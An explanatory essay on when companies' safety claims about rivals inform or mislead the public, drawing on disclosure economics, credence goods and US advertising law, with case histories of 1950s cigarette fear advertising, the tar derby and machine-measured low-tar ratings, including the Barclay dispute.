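# When companies' safety claims about rivals inform the public and when they mislead

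## What a safety claim about a rival is, and when it can be believed

Companies sometimes compete by making claims about the safety of each other's products. A carmaker might say that its sedan protected the driver's head better than a named rival's did in the same 35-mile-an-hour crash test. Anyone with the cars and the right equipment can check this by repeating the test. An AI company might say that it takes safety more seriously than its competitors do. No test settles that, and people who had worked at the company and at a competitor could disagree in good faith.

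A comparative safety claim is a statement, explicit or implied, that one company's product or conduct is safer than a rival's. Cigarette makers, carmakers and drug companies have made such claims, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies made them about one another. The audience is often consumers, but it can also be a court, or a government deciding whose product to restrict.

Many of these claims never mention the rival. An implied claim is what an audience takes a statement to mean beyond its literal words. If a company advertises that an outside laboratory tested its product, many readers will conclude that the product passed and that competing products never had the test. The advertisement states neither, so the company can profit from these conclusions and still defend every word it printed. Fear advertising, which raises a worry about a whole type of product and then offers one brand as the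 remedy, works the same way.

### Safety-washing

A company can also accuse a rival of safety-washing, which means making a product or company look safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. People in AI ethics were using the word by 2018. It spread in 2022 and 2023 among people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, who modeled it on "greenwashing". A standard example of greenwashing is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also cuts the hotel's laundry bill. Such notices probably do save some water, and safety-washing could likewise do a little good. For example, an AI company might set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it no say over releases, but the team could still do useful research. The harm is that a company that gets credit for safety this easily has less reason to take more demanding safety measures.

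The charge is harder to prove than greenwashing. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with the brochure, but there is no agreed measure of adequate AI safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear consensus, in practice or in academia, on what makes an AI system safe. Engineers in older industries mostly used "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In AI, the word now also covers discrimination, damage to democracy, human extinction and milder harms, such as those to a user's emotional wellbeing. So two AI companies can each call themselves safer and both be right, one because its chatbot is gentler with distressed users and the other because its model gives less help to someone building a weapon. Fearnley and Habli add that blurred definitions make it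 easier to pass off a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety. Researchers have looked for this problem in AI safety benchmarks.

Some critics of the word reasonably fear that people will use it to attack anyone whose approach to safety differs from their own. The accusation is stronger when it doesn't depend on a theory of safety, for instance when a company promised to publish its test results before a release and then did not.

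### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

Economists sort products by when the buyer learns how good they are. A shopper can judge the fit of a coat before paying, but the taste of a meal only after eating it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Their typical example was repair work. After a car repair, the driver knows the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

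Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin their review of this research with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. The mechanic then cannot charge for a replacement that never happened, and a customer who knows engines can see whether the old part was worn out. They also cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one. Other differences between the two groups may explain some of that gap, but it is what one would expect if sellers take advantage of buyers who cannot check their advice.

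Safety is often a credence good because the harm is rare, late or hard to trace. A driver who never crashes learns nothing about the airbag. *Product Safety Provision and Consumers' Information* (Marette, Bureau and Gozlan, 2000) analyzes the case where consumers cannot link a disease to a particular product they consumed, such as a food that contained traces of a carcinogen. With AI, the person at risk also may not be the user. Someone who gets good answers from a model for a year has learned very little about whether it would help a stranger plan an attack.

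Markets for credence goods can still work. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers behave honestly under a few conditions. One is that the buyer can verify what the seller supplied or hold the seller liable for supplying too little. Buyers of safety often can't do either, so they have to rely on what companies tell them.

### Why a company with good news should publish it

One hopeful argument is that this need not matter much, because competition and suspicion will together force the facts out. Suppose five carmakers each know their own car's crash-test score, and the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers know the five scores but not which car got which.

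1. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every car as average, a 60. The makers of the 80 and the 100 lose by this, so they publish.
2. The silent cars must now be the 20, the 40 and the 60, which average 40. The maker of the 60 does better by publishing.
3. That leaves the 20 and the 40, with an average of 30, so the maker of the 40 publishes as well.
4. Only the worst car's maker is still silent, and buyers can work out its score exactly.

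Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, and Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year. Milgrom's seller is a salesman who may conceal any of his data but may not misreport it. He never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would, because he could always have given the full facts. The buyer therefore never underrates a product. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, and could overrate some products only by underrating others. So the buyer doesn't overrate any product either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

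The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much, since a salesman with a better number would have given it.

Rivals are a second source of facts about a product, because a competitor has an incentive to point out what the seller left off the label. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that such competition brings out everything relevant. They found that a well-informed buyer who thinks strategically may not need competition. For a buyer who is neither well informed nor strategic, competition is not enough in general, though it can be enough when the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two companies chasing the same customer have opposed interests over which of them is safer,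 but not over a hazard that both of their products share, since both do best if neither mentions it.

### Where the argument breaks down

The argument depends on verifiable claims, penalties that deter lying, and an audience that treats silence as a bad sign. Milgrom assumes that a salesman cannot lie, on the grounds that a product demonstration would expose him or truth-in-advertising laws would stop him. Vaccari (2023) observes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that in many situations a party can misreport at a reasonable cost. Such situations are likely with safety claims, because a false statement about a credence good may never be discovered.

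The buyer must also be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since it means the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In the crash-test example, buyers knew that every maker had a score. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell whether a silent company had a bad result or had never run the test. A company that expects a bad result then has a reason not to run the test.

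A buyer with limited time may not learn everything relevant, even when the seller is honest and the buyer is wary. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item on the list. The buyer isn't fooled, but never learns the remaining facts. A 30-second commercial and a launch-day chart of hand-picked test results are both close to this case. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with a lower lifetime cost, where a careful customer would want to know which furnaces are not on the chart.

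In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how suspicious people are when information is withheld. In a simple game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or had not shown. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they had not seen, at least without repeated feedback.

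That condition about feedback is hard to meet for safety, because the buyer of a credence good gets almost none. The players also knew that the sender had information they could not see. People who read an advertisement often do not know this, so the experiment may overstate how sceptical real audiences are. However, journalists, regulators and rivals can be suspicious on the public's behalf, which nobody in the game could do.

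### How far a claim should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on all this. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before the company makes it, *a* the chance that the company would make the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance that it would make the claim if it were false. After hearing the claim, a reader should believe it with probability

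*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's product is safer than its rival's, and the company then claims that it is. If the company would make that claim 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the reader's estimate should rise only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If the company would make it only 10% of the time when it was false, the same claim should raise the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

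The rule applies to silence too. In the table, the reader again starts at 50%, and a company with a true claim makes it 90% of the time.

| Chance the company makes the claim when it is false | Belief after the claim | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

Silence counts heavily against a company only in the bottom row. Where any company would make the claim, staying quiet makes a company look only slightly worse. The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who began at 10% would reach only 50% after hearing the bottom-row claim.

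A company that gains customers by criticizing a rival's safety may still be telling the truth, and its motive is no evidence that the rival is safe. But the motive makes it more likely that the company would have made the accusation even if it were false, so the accusation is weaker evidence. "We take safety more seriously" is weak evidence because any company can say it and nobody can refute it. An accusation that names the product, the version and the test is stronger evidence, because the rival can repeat the test and embarrass the accuser if the accusation is false.

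A claim moves further down the table when it would be more expensive to make if it were false. A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would be too expensive for a company whose claim was false. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on education, in which talented workers get more schooling than less talented ones because it takes them less effort, so employers can read a degree as a sign of talent. A long warranty on a washing machine is also a costly signal, because the maker of a bad machine would have to pay out on it far more often than the maker of a reliable one.

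Expense alone does not make a safety claim credible. A national advertising campaign costs an honest company and a dishonest one about the same, so it shows only that the company has the budget. Accepting legal liability for harm, or letting outside testers examine the product and publish what they find, may be a better signal, though each has limits. Liability deters little where victims cannot trace the harm to its source, which is the credence-good problem again. A company that delays a product on safety grounds may also sacrifice less than it appears to, because the product may not have been ready or the publicity may have been worth more than the lost sales.

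### What US law adds

US law provides some of the penalties that the disclosure argument relies on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, whether through false statements, implied claims or omissions. A competitor can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, if a company's advertising misrepresents its own product or the competitor's. The competitor generally doesn't have to show how people understood a claim that is literally false, but it usually does if the claim is true but misleading, often with a consumer survey. The FTC also requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and it generally expects scientific evidence for claims about health and safety. It can therefore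 act because an advertiser had no adequate evidence, whereas a competitor who sues must ordinarily prove that the claim was false or misleading.

These checks work best on claims that can be verified. Courts treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer would rely on, so a company that says only that it cares more about safety than its rivals will probably never have to prove it. The rules apply to commercial advertising and generally don't cover testimony to Congress, court filings or a chief executive's essays on public policy, though companies often use these to say what they think of a rival's safety.

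## Cigarette makers warn smokers about other brands, 1952 to 1960

From 1952 to 1954, four of the six big American cigarette makers ran advertisements that played on smokers' fear of disease. All the companies' cigarettes carried the same hazard, so the industry as a whole would have benefited from silence about it. The business press thought the advertisements were driving customers away from smoking altogether, but the companies kept running them.

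*Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) draws on trade magazines, FTC records and old advertisements to argue that rivalry between cigarette makers taught smokers about the dangers of smoking until regulators stopped it. Calfee was an economist at the FTC and thought his own agency had made matters worse.

### Before the cancer studies

Cigarette makers made health claims in their advertising for decades before anyone had good evidence that smoking killed. Most of these claims were about symptoms smokers could notice themselves, as in Old Gold's slogan "not a cough in a carload."

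In 1942 *Reader's Digest* published tar and nicotine measurements for the leading cigarettes to show that the brands hardly differed. Old Gold came out lowest, with 9% less nicotine than the average of five leading brands, so its maker, Lorillard, advertised the result and invited smokers to read the article. The FTC sued and won. Lorillard had reported the ranking correctly but left out the magazine's opinion that the differences were insignificant.

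The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought similar cases against most of the big makers. In its decision on Camel, *In the Matter of R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1950), the FTC found that no two people would take in the same amount of smoke from the same number of cigarettes. Calfee recounts that it also found that moderate smoking did no appreciable harm to people in normal health, and that it barred Reynolds from claiming that Camels were easier on the throat than other brands. In two other cases, it concluded that makers could not feasibly produce cigarettes with much less tar or nicotine. But each order named a particular brand, so it didn't cover any brand a company might launch later.

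### Fear advertising, 1952 to 1954

In 1950 a British study and an American one each found that people with lung cancer were disproportionately smokers. Another British study followed in 1952, and in 1953 researchers produced cancer in laboratory animals with tar from cigarette smoke. These results did not prove that smoking caused lung cancer in people. The human studies looked back at patients' past habits, so other explanations were possible, and as late as July 1954 the American Cancer Society said only that the evidence justified a "suspicion" that smoking made lung cancer more likely.

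Lorillard, one of the smallest of the six manufacturers, moved first. In 1952 it launched Kent, which had a new "Micronite" filter, and advertised that Kent took out "more nicotine and tars than any other leading cigarette." On television it showed the dark stain that smoke left on the filter. Philip Morris soon announced that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking," Brown and Williamson offered "double-barrelled protection" with Viceroy, and Liggett & Myers called its L&M filter "just what the doctor ordered." Lorillard also used the FTC's ruling against it in the Old Gold case. The FTC had held that the leading brands were much the same, so Lorillard advertised that no other leading cigarette was less irritating than Old Gold, citing the United States government as its authority.

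Smokers had no way to check these claims, though a laboratory could test some of them. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, tested cigarettes because it thought smokers would find no reliable answers in the "hazy, happy, healthy world of cigarette advertising." In February 1953, it reported 1.0 milligram of nicotine per cigarette for Kent, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 for the five major brands. Kent's tar score was 7, while theirs ranged from 11 to 16.

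Lorillard's claim that Kent's filter let through less tar and nicotine was true at the time. But Lorillard also promised "real health protection" without evidence, because nobody yet knew whether smokers who took in less tar were less likely to get cancer. The claim about Kent also did not apply to most other filter cigarettes, which were usually longer than ordinary ones and gave about 20% more nicotine than cigarettes without a filter.

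Cigarette sales per head fell by 2.8% in 1953 and by 6.1% in 1954. As of 1985, when Calfee wrote, the only steeper one-year fall had come in 1983, when the federal government doubled the cigarette tax. The fall also weakened the leading brands. The five best-selling regular-size brands had more than 90% of sales in 1950 and 50% in 1955.

### Why the small companies attacked

*Business Week* asked in 1953 why cigarette makers kept running advertisements that hurt the whole industry. Calfee answered that the companies did not share the damage equally. When one company's advertisements frighten smokers, every manufacturer loses customers who quit, but that company can also win customers from its rivals.

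Suppose a campaign shrinks the whole market by 5%. To sell as many cigarettes as before, a company with a share *s* of the old market needs a share of *s*/0.95 of the new one. The table shows the result for companies of different sizes. The first three sizes match real market shares in 1952.

| Share before the campaign | Extra share needed to break even | Part of rivals' remaining sales it must win |
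|---|---|---|
| 6% (Lorillard; Brown and Williamson) | 0.3 points | 1 in 300 |
| 9% (Philip Morris) | 0.5 points | 1 in 190 |
| 20% (Liggett & Myers) | 1.1 points | 1 in 75 |
| 35% (hypothetical leader) | 1.8 points | 1 in 35 |

Every company in the table has to raise its market share by about one twentieth of its current level. A large company must therefore win many more smokers than a small one, and from a smaller pool of rivals' customers. These calculations leave out the cost of the advertising and the likelihood that rivals will retaliate.

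The companies behaved much as this predicts. American Tobacco and Reynolds, which together had 59% of the market in 1952, avoided fear advertising even when they launched their own filter brands in 1954. They advertised the taste and the presence of a filter, and let their competitors' campaigns persuade smokers that they needed one. All four smaller companies used fear advertising. Philip Morris once tried a milder tone, but returned to fear advertising after its sales faltered. Brown and Williamson, which depended most on filter cigarettes, was the only one of the six to sell more in 1954 than in 1953.

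Liggett & Myers fits less well, since it was the third-largest company and had a lot to lose. It had avoided health advertising in earlier years, so it was under no FTC order, which may have made the tactic more attractive. Timing also mattered, because the cancer studies had already frightened smokers and a company could exploit that fear without paying to create it. Once several companies were doing so, one more campaign did the market little extra harm.

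### The companies agree to keep quiet

The manufacturers also tried to stop fighting among themselves, though this came out in full only much later. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a federal racketeering case, Kessler (2006) ruled that the tobacco companies had defrauded consumers in most of the areas the government had alleged. The findings went back to a 1953 meeting of the presidents of five of the six big manufacturers, all except Liggett & Myers. According to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief defending the government's victory, the companies agreed there that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its product was "less risky than others."

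On January 4, 1954, cigarette companies published a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to pay for objective research. A court later found that the companies had already documented a large number of carcinogens in cigarette smoke by then. In 2009, an appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling that the companies were liable. Their lawyer told the appeals court that the companies disagreed with the findings of fact but were not challenging any of them.

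The government had alleged a wider agreement. According to the summary of the complaint in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, the companies had also agreed not to carry out certain biological research, and a less hazardous cigarette would have amounted to an admission that the existing ones were dangerous. The government lost its claim about safer products. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler found no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

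The agreement did not last long. Brown and Williamson, whose president had been at the meeting, was still making health claims late in 1954, after the other companies had stopped. Two decades before the judgment, Calfee had argued that any such agreement would probably fail, because the smaller companies would always be tempted to break it unless the government helped enforce it.

### Filters without figures, 1954 to 1957

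The government did help, although for other reasons. In September 1954 the FTC told manufacturers about new advertising guides, which it formally issued a year later. The guides ruled out references to the throat, the lungs or other parts of the body, and to doctors, nerves and digestion. A company could mention tar or nicotine only if it had "competent scientific proof" that its claim was true and that the difference was significant. Advertisers now needed evidence before making such a claim, whereas previously the FTC had to show that the claim was false. This was an early form of the substantiation rule that the FTC later applied to advertising in general.

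*Business Week* doubted that the FTC could have enforced all of this in court and suspected that it was counting on the industry's fear of another cancer scare. By late 1955 almost every company had indeed turned to advertising taste, though the trade press had noticed fewer fear advertisements even before the guides went out. Calfee wrote in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, a shorter version of his argument for the magazine *Regulation*, that the guides took away "the most potent weapon small firms had for harassing big ones." Sales recovered strongly in 1955.

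Smokers were still worried and kept switching to filter cigarettes, whose share of the market grew from 10% in 1954 to about 35% in 1957. A company could advertise that its cigarette had a filter, describe how the filter was made and praise the taste of the smoke, but it could not say how much tar the filter stopped. *Consumer Reports* had published no new ratings since 1953, so smokers had no other way of finding out.

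Under these rules a company gained little from an effective filter. By 1955 Kent delivered about six times as much tar and four times as much nicotine as in the first tests. In 1957 Lorillard replaced Kent's special filter with an ordinary, less effective one. Filtered Kent then gave more tar and nicotine than Lorillard's own unfiltered Old Gold, and Reynolds' filtered Winston gave more than its unfiltered Camel.

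The guides may not be entirely to blame. Smokers like flavor and nicotine, and a strong filter removes both, so Lorillard had a reason to loosen Kent's filter whatever the rules were. But the guides prevented any competitor with a better filter from pointing out the change, and Kent kept its good reputation. Pollay and Dewhirst, in *The dark side of marketing seemingly “Light” cigarettes*, describe how some manufacturers established a brand as healthy and then relied on that reputation while the product got stronger. Kent's comparison with other brands had been accurate in 1953, and smokers went on believing it without Lorillard having to repeat it.

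### The tar derby, 1957 to 1960

Outsiders ended the silence in 1957. In March, *Consumer Reports* published new ratings showing that most filters did little. That month, a study group of cancer and heart organizations concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, moved toward the same conclusion in July. That summer, *Reader's Digest* ran two articles on filters, and Congress held hearings on how companies advertised them. Ernst Wynder, a cancer researcher who had worked on the 1950 American study, testified that makers could cut tar and nicotine by 40% and that this would probably reduce the risk of cancer.

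The FTC now let companies quote published tar and nicotine figures in their advertising. Lorillard improved Kent's filter and advertised it with bar graphs, Philip Morris offered a Marlboro with "22% less tar, 34% less nicotine," and Liggett & Myers called its new brand Duke the "lowest tar of all lo-tar cigarettes." The trade called this the tar derby. Reynolds and American Tobacco again left tar and nicotine out of their advertising, though they also improved their filters.

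Calfee cites later estimates of the nicotine in the average cigarette sold, weighted by each brand's sales:

| Year | Nicotine per cigarette | Tar and nicotine advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 3.01 mg | Almost none |
| 1957 | 2.76 mg | Returns during the year |
| 1958 | 2.22 mg | Widespread |
| 1959 | 1.82 mg | Widespread |
| 1960 | 1.93 mg | Ends early in the year |

That is a fall of about 40% in four years, and tar probably fell by roughly the same proportion. Part of the fall came from smokers switching brands, but the makers also changed the cigarettes. Nicotine in unfiltered cigarettes fell from about 2.9 milligrams in 1955 to 2.2 in 1958, only a few years after the FTC had found such reductions unachievable.

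Sources disagree about how reliable the advertising was. According to a National Cancer Institute history, the companies had no standard test, so the derby's claims were inconsistent and gave smokers no meaningful way to compare brands. Stanford University, which holds a collection of tobacco advertising, calls the FTC's guides relatively ineffective and the science behind some brands' figures dubious. Calfee maintained that companies mostly relied on competent figures from outside sources and apparently didn't rig tests to suit their own brands.

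Individual advertisements could mislead. In 1958 Philip Morris printed the seal of the "United States Testing Co" in advertisements for Parliament, and Pollay and Dewhirst note that readers readily mistook this private firm for a government agency. But the decline in the table doesn't depend on what the companies said in their advertisements. Smokers could also find fair comparisons in *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest*, each of which tested many brands in the same way.

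In late 1959 the FTC told the manufacturers that it would treat any figure for tar or nicotine as an implied claim that the cigarette was better for health, and would require evidence of the benefit. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so nobody could have had such evidence for a new kind of cigarette. In February 1960 the FTC announced that all six companies had agreed to stop advertising tar and nicotine. Lorillard, which had been advertising Kent as the filter brand with the least tar and nicotine, now promised smokers "a real good smoke."

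The FTC had reason for its policy. Smokers surely did read "less tar" as "safer," and the Surgeon General had said in November 1959 that no filter or treatment of tobacco had been shown to materially reduce the hazard of lung cancer. The policy also suited the market leaders. The press at the time expected Reynolds and American Tobacco to gain and the companies with new low-tar brands to suffer. One advertiser compared the rule to letting a company invent a better mousetrap and then forbidding it to mention "mice or traps."

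Within months, according to *Time*'s *TOBACCO*, the American Cancer Society asked the FTC to reconsider, and Wynder told the magazine he feared the decision had been a mistake. When *Reader's Digest* tested cigarettes again in 1963, it found no substantial change since 1961 and blamed the FTC. Progress may also have stalled because the first reductions were the easiest to make.

### Did rivalry inform smokers?

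Calfee concluded that competition had done more for smokers than regulation had. Small companies, for selfish reasons, reminded the public that smoking was dangerous before the federal government had reported it, and then competed to lower tar. Each time, the FTC demanded proof that scientists could not yet supply, and the information disappeared. He thought a strict substantiation rule did the most damage in markets where the evidence was new and uncertain.

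Calfee's claim about motives is well supported, since the companies that attacked were the ones with the least to lose. It is harder to show that smokers learned of the danger from those companies' advertising. They could also read about the cancer studies in newspapers, *Reader's Digest* and *Consumer Reports*, and many would have cut down without Kent's advertisements. Calfee's best reply is a comparison with 1964, when the Surgeon General issued a much more authoritative report. It received enormous publicity, but there was no fear advertising, and smoking fell by only 3.5%. By then, however, the news was less shocking, and many of the smokers who were easiest to frighten had presumably quit or switched to filters. Calfee did not try to quantify the effect of the FTC's actions.

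The companies agreed with one another in 1953 to stop the fear campaigns, after two years of falling sales and before the FTC circulated its guides. This complicates his account, which attributes the end of the campaigns mostly to the FTC. The guides probably made it safer for each company to keep its promise, because its competitors were now under the same restriction.

A more serious problem for the argument is that cigarette sales per head rose quickly during the tar derby, even as the medical evidence against smoking grew stronger. Calfee acknowledged this but pointed out that nicotine consumption per head still fell. Pollay and Dewhirst, who reviewed about 150 internal industry documents, argue instead that the companies meant filter advertising to calm worried smokers and offer them an alternative to quitting. The industry's advertising spending in the main media rose from about $55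 million in 1952 to about $150 million in 1959. However, many of the most revealing documents that Pollay and Dewhirst quote date from the 1960s and 1970s, so those documents are better evidence of what executives thought later than of what Lorillard intended in 1952.

Filters seem to have attracted the smokers most likely to consider quitting. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) quotes 1967 consumer research for Brown and Williamson that described men who smoked filter cigarettes as apprehensive and said they "think about death." An advertisement that warned about other brands and offered a filter gave such smokers both a reason to quit and a reason to keep smoking. The sales figures suggest that the warning had the stronger effect in 1953 and 1954. After 1955, when the companies had dropped the warning and kept the filter, sales grew.

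It is uncertain whether the smokers who switched were any safer. Calfee believed that lower tar had reduced lung cancer deaths roughly in proportion, but in his longer paper he found that researchers did not agree about its effect on heart disease. Two decades later, the court in the racketeering case found that the companies had long known that filtered and low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce risk. One reason to doubt the benefit is that smokers tend to puff harder or more often on weaker cigarettes to get the same nicotine, a habit called compensation.

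Tar and nicotine levels were also only proxies for safety, which nobody could measure directly. Lorillard advertised that it had found the original Kent's filter material in an atomic energy plant, where the material removed microscopic impurities from the air. The material was based on asbestos, whose fibers can cause lung cancer when people inhale them. Kent had the lowest tar score of any well-known brand in the 1953 tests, but that score did not reflect the asbestos in its filter.

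## Low-tar cigarettes and the official measurement that misled, 1967 to 2010

The 1960 agreement that ended tar and nicotine advertising lasted six years. *Marketing Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (Pollay and Dewhirst, 2001) quotes a document showing that Kent's tar rose from 14 milligrams in 1961 to 19 in 1966. In 1966 the Public Health Service said the evidence strongly suggested that less tar meant less harm. The FTC then let companies advertise tar and nicotine levels again, as long as they used one standard test and made no health claim.

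The FTC opened its own testing laboratory in 1967. In 1970 it proposed requiring the results in every cigarette advertisement, but dropped the plan when the main manufacturers agreed to print them voluntarily. This seemed to fix the worst fault of the tar derby, which was that each company had chosen its own test. Smokers could now compare brands using figures from a government laboratory.

### How the machine smoked a cigarette

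The laboratory's smoking machine drew a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) gives that length as 23 millimeters for an unfiltered cigarette. On a filtered one, the machine stopped 3 millimeters short of the paper wrapped around the filter. Technicians then measured the tar and nicotine the machine had collected. The procedure did not fix the number of puffs, so a cigarette that burned faster got fewer.

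Every brand was tested the same way, and another laboratory with the same equipment could check the figures. The FTC never said that the figures showed how much tar a smoker inhaled. *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by Peeler, a member of the agency's staff, quotes the FTC's 1967 statement that "No two human smokers smoke in the same way." The FTC claimed only that the figures allowed comparisons, so that someone who smoked a 10-milligram cigarette and a 20-milligram one in the same way would get half as much tar from the first.

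But many smokers compensate for a weak cigarette, so they do not smoke weak and strong ones in the same way.

### Air holes and bigger puffs

A manufacturer could lower a cigarette's tar rating by fitting a filter that trapped more tar, but smokers disliked the loss of flavor. It could also use filter ventilation, a ring of tiny holes punched in the paper around the filter. Part of the machine's 35-milliliter puff then came in through the holes as clean air, and less came through the burning tobacco. Faster-burning paper lowered the rating too, because the machine took fewer puffs before the cigarette burned down.

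A smoker can undo all of this without noticing, by covering some of the holes with fingers or lips and by taking bigger and more frequent puffs. *How the Tobacco Industry Continues to Dupe the Public*, Goldberg's (2007) testimony to a Senate committee, describes a national survey in which two thirds of people who smoked light cigarettes did not know about the holes or did not understand that covering them increased their exposure to tar.

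Suppose a testing machine takes ten puffs from a cigarette without holes and collects 1.2 milligrams of tar from each, for a rating of 12 milligrams. The maker then adds holes so that three quarters of each puff is fresh air, and the rating falls to 3 milligrams. A smoker who covers some of the holes and puffs harder than the machine takes in more tar than that.

| | Machine | Smoker |
|---|---|---|
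| Number of puffs | 10 | 12 |
| Size of each puff | 35 ml | 50 ml |
| Part of the puff that is outside air | 75% | 50% |
| Smoke drawn through the tobacco, in total | 87.5 ml | 300 ml |
| Tar | 3 mg | about 10 mg |

The smoker gets more than three times the advertised amount of tar. If this person used to smoke the 12-milligram version the way the machine does, switching cut their tar intake by about a seventh, although the rating fell by three quarters. The example assumes that every milliliter of smoke carries the same amount of tar, which is only roughly true of real cigarettes.

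Manufacturers saw this in their own laboratories. Goldberg quotes a 1975 Philip Morris study in which Marlboro smokers took larger puffs on Marlboro Lights and got no less smoke. A study of 800 smokers by Gio Gori, a consultant to Brown and Williamson, found a smaller effect. The smokers' blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, differed by only 30 to 40% between cigarettes whose nicotine ratings differed by a factor of seven. The ratings carried some information but greatly exaggerated the differences between brands.

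The FTC had an early chance to look into this in 1977, when Lorillard complained that the machine's holder covered the air holes on some cigarettes and so raised their ratings. Lorillard asked the FTC to insert the cigarettes less deeply. The FTC invited comments, including on whether the holder should leave uncovered the part that smokers cover with their lips and fingers. Seven companies replied, but none addressed whether a new depth would be closer to the way people smoked, and the FTC did not change the test.

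### The Barclay dispute

Brown and Williamson test-marketed a cigarette called Barclay in September 1980 and launched it nationally in January 1981. The launch cost $150 million, the most anyone had spent on a new cigarette. The FTC's machine measured 1 milligram of tar, one of the lowest ratings of any brand, and the company advertised Barclay as "99% tar free." Within six months it had more than 1% of the American market.

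An ordinary ventilated filter mixes air and smoke inside it. Barclay's filter kept them apart by carrying the air straight to the smoker's mouth through four grooves along its outside. The machine's holder left these grooves open, but smokers blocked them because the grooves ended where the lips closed around the cigarette.

Other cigarette makers worked this out within weeks of the test launch, according to internal documents cited in *An extremely compensatible cigarette by design* (Kozlowski, Dreschel and colleagues, 2005). Lorillard noted that Barclay seemed to give two to three times as much smoke as Carlton, which was also rated at 1 milligram. Philip Morris, Reynolds and American Tobacco each considered making a similar filter, and Philip Morris began a project to do so. Kozlowski and colleagues found no evidence that any of these copies went on sale. Reynolds and Philip Morris did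 not complain to the FTC that the 1-milligram claim was misleading until 1981, when Barclay was already taking customers.

The FTC asked all the big manufacturers for evidence and hired three outside experts to review it. The main findings were these:

| Source of the figure | Stake in the result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| FTC machine | None | 1 mg of tar |
| Study for Philip Morris | Sold competing brands | Lips cut Barclay's outside air by about a third, and other brands' hardly at all |
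| Study by Reynolds | Sold competing brands | Lips cut Barclay's outside air by almost half, and that of Reynolds' own brand Now not at all |
| Study of 288 smokers by Gori | Worked for Barclay's maker | Barclay smokers took in 1.5 to 2 times as much nicotine as smokers of other 1 mg brands |
| The FTC's three experts | None | Estimates from 3 to 7 mg of tar |

A modest loss of air greatly increases the smoke in each puff of a heavily ventilated cigarette. If four fifths of a puff is air, only one fifth is smoke. If the puff stays the same size, removing a third of the air more than doubles the smoke, and removing half of the air triples it.

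Gori argued that Barclay had more nicotine per unit of tar, and that its smokers therefore got no more tar than smokers of other 1-milligram brands. But he had compared it only with those brands. A smaller study for Reynolds included a 5-milligram brand, and its results suggested that Barclay did deliver more tar.

The FTC decided in June 1982 that Barclay's tar rating was wrong, but Brown and Williamson sued and delayed the announcement until April 1983. After the FTC withdrew the rating, the company kept advertising "1 mg tar" and changed only the small print, which now credited "a recognized method used by B & W and supported by independent laboratories." The FTC then took the company to court.

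Brown and Williamson argued in its defense that the FTC's system was so flawed that it was itself deceptive. In an earlier lawsuit in another court, the company had said that the public had "come to accept and rely upon those numbers," which now counted against it. Gesell (1983), in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, ruled that compensation raised serious questions about the ratings, but that they still gave smokers some useful information and nobody had shown that a better method was feasible. He found the "1 mg" claim deceptive because readers would think Barclay delivered as little tar as other 1-milligram cigarettes.

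He allowed the claim "99% tar free." The surveys showed that people took it as a general claim that the cigarette was low in tar, and by weight it was true of any cigarette with up to about 5 milligrams of tar.

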